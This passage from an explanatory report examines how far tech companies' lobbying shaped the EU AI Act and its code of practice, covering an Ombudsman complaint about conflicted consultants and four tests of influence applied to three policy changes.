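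Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced that they would take the matter to the European Ombudsman on 4 June 2025. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration in EU institutions but cannot cancel a contract or change the code. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reported that the groups relied on the Commission's own tender, which excluded organisations whose conflicting interests might harm their work. The groups also had a precedent in the Ombudsman's 2020 warning to the Commission about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the groups had first complained to the Commission and received no response.

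The complaint seems to have had no public result. In spring 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described three ongoing inquiries into AI, none of which concerned the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. Her office does not appear to have published a decision on the consultants since.

One of the three inquiries examined possible gaps between the code and the AI Act, including on energy use. Anjinho closed an inquiry on models' energy consumption in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). This independent scrutiny concerned what the rules achieve and did not establish whether companies had caused any gap.

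Access will matter again when standards bodies write the harmonised standards that are meant to replace the code. An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that large companies could send one employee to a standards group along with six or seven consultants, who did not have to name their clients. One anonymous account is weak evidence, but the secrecy it describes makes better evidence hard to get. In November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how these bodies develop AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

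### Evidence from two campaign groups

Most of this evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying. Many of the press reports repeat these groups' findings, so they are not independent confirmation. SOMO's account of lobbying on the AI Act also relies on an interview with a Corporate Europe Observatory researcher.

The groups' source material is fairly reliable. Anyone can consult the Transparency Register, and Corporate Europe Observatory published in full the company papers it had obtained from the Swedish government. Their interpretation calls for more caution because they look for cases in which companies got their way. For instance, when Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the AI omnibus with lobbying papers, they quoted Meta's request to pause the AI Act alongside the Commission's proposal to delay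 only part of it. Readers could easily take this as a success for Meta, although the company had asked for much more.

Independent academic studies that measure companies' influence on the Act or the code are hard to find. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the rules to Parliament and the Council, but either could have taken its ideas from companies. Political scientists commonly study lobbying in three ways: by reconstructing how officials reached a decision, asking participants who was influential, or comparing the outcome with what each side wanted. The campaign groups mainly use the third, which cannot distinguish influence from luck, since a company may want something that officials would have done anyway.

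### Four tests of influence

A combination of these methods gives four questions to ask about any change:

1. Did the company ask for the change before it happened?
2. Does the new text match what the company proposed, ideally in its wording?
3. Did the officials responsible give the same reason as the company?
4. Is every other explanation insufficient?

In a paper, Microsoft asked governments to delete references to independent experts. Parliament had already made those experts optional, so the paper cannot explain that change, although the company may have made the same request in its earlier meetings with members of Parliament.

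The third test relies on official explanations, which are not always complete. In late October 2025 the Commission said it was not considering a pause in applying the AI Act. Three weeks later it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

The fourth test is very strict, because a good lobbyist asks for things that officials can justify on other grounds. A change that passes only the first three may still be due to lobbying, but the evidence of influence is weaker. The table applies the tests to two changes that companies got and one they did not.

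| Test | Compulsory outside testing dropped, November 2023 | Discrimination made an optional risk, March 2025 | Pause in the duties on models, requested in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request came first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text matches | Yes, but a deletion has no wording to compare | Yes in substance | No |
| Same reason | Unclear | Partly | No |
| No other cause suffices | No | No | No change to explain |

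#### Outside testing in the Act

Google objected before Spain removed the requirement, but opposition from France, Germany and Italy is enough to explain why Spain cut the text so heavily.

That revolt may have resulted from lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha. If these two start-ups, which had small budgets, persuaded Paris and Berlin, then companies did cause the change. Counting Google's and Microsoft's meetings in Brussels would not reveal that influence.

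That explanation also has a problem, because Aleph Alpha had publicly supported outside testing of closed models. The start-ups probably helped turn their governments against binding rules for models in general, and compulsory testing disappeared along with several other duties. This is good evidence that European companies influenced the deal, but much weaker evidence that anyone in Paris or Berlin specifically wanted to drop outside testing.

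#### Discrimination in the code

The discrimination example does best on the second test, because the chairs made the specific change that Google and Microsoft had requested.

On the third test, both the companies and the chairs made arguments about what belongs in the code. The companies told governments that the code's requirements went beyond the AI Act, and the chairs preferred to leave discrimination to other rules. The companies also said the requirements would stifle innovation, but the chairs did not give that as a reason for moving discrimination.

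The case for influence falls short on the fourth test because the Act's definition of systemic risk gave the chairs their own reason for the change. The minutes of the developers' workshops could help settle how much lobbying mattered. Lobbying would explain little if the chairs were already planning the change before the companies raised it, but a lot if they had defended the compulsory assessment until the companies objected.

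#### The pause that companies did not get

In 2025, large European companies, Meta and the US government all asked for a pause that would have included the duties on models, and the industry's lobbying budget had never been higher. The duties still began to apply on time, and the omnibus did not change them.

This failure is important evidence because the campaign groups' figures on money and meetings would have led us to expect the opposite. Companies had at least as much access in 2025 as in 2023, and stronger political support, but they got less of what they wanted on models. The difference was that in 2023 negotiators could grant a request by dropping a duty from a draft, whereas in 2025 the Commission would have had to ask Parliament and the Council to suspend a law they had already passed.

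The request may still have had an effect that the four tests cannot detect. Once Meta and others had demanded a pause for the whole Act, a delay limited to the high-risk rules looked moderate. But the Commission could have proposed that delay anyway, because the technical standards were late. Showing that the larger demand made a difference would require evidence of what officials had planned before they received it.
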